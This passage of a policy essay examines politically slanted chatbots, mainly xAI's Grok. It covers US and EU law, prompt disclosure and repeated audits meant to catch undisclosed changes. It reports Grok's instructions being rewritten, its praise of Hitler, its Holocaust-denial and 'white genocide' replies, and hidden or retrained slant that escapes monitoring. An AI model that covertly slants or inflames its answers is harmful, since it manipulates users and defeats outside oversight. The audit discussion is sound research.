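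Vance is right that most audits find a left lean in mainstream chatbots, but a lean alone doesn't show that anyone intended it. The evidence of intent is much stronger for Grok, because xAI rewrote its instructions after Musk complained about its answers. Other chatbot makers' choices have had political effects too. The executive order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers. Brookings describes a similar episode with Google's Gemini and suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training.

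Democrats worry more about companies trying to please the Trump administration. Brookings mentions Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" and Amazon's $40 million deal for a documentary about Melania Trump. In Brookings' 2025 tests, though, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had clearly moved right.

Officials can also pressure companies without passing a law. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers a campaign against chatbots that ranked Trump last among presidents. Two legal experts told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position, citing a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against New York for pressing insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association.

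The administration has itself supported a company that claims a right to choose its model's views. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department joined the suit (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). xAI said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems (Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026), and it calls developing a model an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). If courts agree, a state would find it equally hard to push a model's views left or right, whether the model is Grok or Claude.

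### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and an inflammatory chatbot would fall under the ban only if it met every part of the definition. The Act doesn't regulate political slant directly.

1. Someone must put the system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. A company offering the chatbot to Europeans would meet this condition wherever it was based.
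2. The system must use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A hidden instruction to enrage users could well qualify. Open insults from a chatbot that advertises its politics are harder to call deceptive.
3. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Regulators who can prove the effect don't also have to prove that the operator wanted it.
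4. People must make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made. Coming to dislike a party more is a feeling, so regulators would have to point to something like a vote, a donation or an assault.
5. The result must be significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Political anger alone would probably fail the last two tests. The Act's introduction mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and making a voter angrier does not necessarily cause any of these. A chatbot that goaded someone into attacking a politician would be a much clearer case. A regulator might argue that a distorted election harms a whole group of people, but the examples in the introduction give that argument little support.

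The ban also applies to open models, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. Someone who retrained such a model and shared it privately would still be hard to find.

The Act separately classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An operator could try to avoid these duties by saying its chatbot was intended for news or entertainment. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

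Metaxa and Engler point to the EU's code of practice, under which developers of large models must reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. They think this could include manipulation of political answers. But the code is voluntary and aimed at developers of the most capable models, so it probably wouldn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

The Digital Services Act addresses the political problem more directly by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic discourse, even from legal content. X is one of these platforms and Grok replies to users there, so the duty can cover both open and covert slant in Grok's replies. The duty doesn't cover a partisan chatbot with a small audience on its own website, which falls below the threshold, or a downloaded model, which isn't a platform.

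The main European proceedings over Grok have concerned sexualized images made with the chatbot and replies that denied the Holocaust. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 that centred on the images, and French prosecutors have examined the replies. Because Holocaust denial is a crime in France, the French case is a poor guide to how European authorities would treat a legal but slanted answer about immigration.

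### Publishing prompts and labelling ads

Disclosure laws have a better chance in US courts than neutrality laws. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures "unduly burden expression", a test that is easier for a state to meet than strict scrutiny. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that legislatures can require transparency from AI platforms, so disclosure requirements have support on the right as well.

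xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, and it began posting them online. This made it easier for outsiders to follow the changes that July. But the company has opposed compulsory disclosure. It sued California over a law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains.

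xAI seems to have kept its promise only in part. The hidden text that Convovo found in its requests to Grok in October 2026 may only have told Grok how to use its search tool, but outsiders can't check that. Hickok adds that xAI first released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model's risks. A later version acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about fixing it, and the document for Grok 4.1 doesn't mention bias.

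Even a complete prompt doesn't show slant that a company added by fine-tuning. Disclosure would also do little about an openly partisan chatbot, whose users already know its side and may have chosen it for that reason. xAI's promise also doesn't bind anyone who retrains another company's model.

Political advertising offers some evidence of how often people disclose AI use. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and that more than 70% of them didn't disclose it. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that the $187 million spent for the midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total of about $60,000. Groups affiliated with Republicans paid for about 90% of the ads.

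Some of these videos used AI only in place of stock footage and weren't deceptive. Viewers could learn from a label how a video was made, but not whether its claims were true. Advertising rules also don't cover a chatbot's ordinary answers. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found state proposals on election misinformation from chatbots, but no enacted laws.

### Catching quiet changes

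Researchers can look for undisclosed slant without waiting for a new law. Metaxa and Engler propose asking many models the same questions every day or week and saving all the answers. Companies alter models and prompts without announcing it, so a single audit can miss a change, and researchers can't go back to test what a chatbot would have answered last month.

The faulty update that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler was active for about 16 hours. A weekly test at a random time would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of falling within those hours, and a daily test about a 2 in 3 chance. Users noticed the praise because Grok posted it publicly.

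Metaxa's AI Watchman project found that GPT-4.1 may have refused Israel-related content more often in August 2025. Another project, which ran for four months, found sudden changes in models' answers about the 2024 presidential election. Neither finding proves that a company changed its policy, but regular records at least help outsiders decide what to investigate.

Monitoring on this scale is expensive. Metaxa and Engler found that researchers need to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. Asking five models 300 questions 20 times each week would produce 30,000 answers, or about 1.6 million a year. Metaxa and Engler want companies to make research access cheaper and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits. Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure because, according to Brookings, there is no known shared industry benchmark for political bias.

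Scoring only slant could miss a chatbot that inflames its users. Researchers would also need to count insults and blame, and to hold longer conversations in which the tester sounds angry at the other party. They would need volunteers' real accounts, as in the Princeton audit, to catch slant that depends on a user's history.

Researchers can monitor both Arya and Grok, whether or not their operators admit to a slant. But they can't monitor a retrained model that circulates in a private group, because they wouldn't know it existed. An operator who wanted a large audience for such a model would probably need to rent computers or use an app store, and the companies that provide these could refuse. A small group could run the model on its own machines without needing either.
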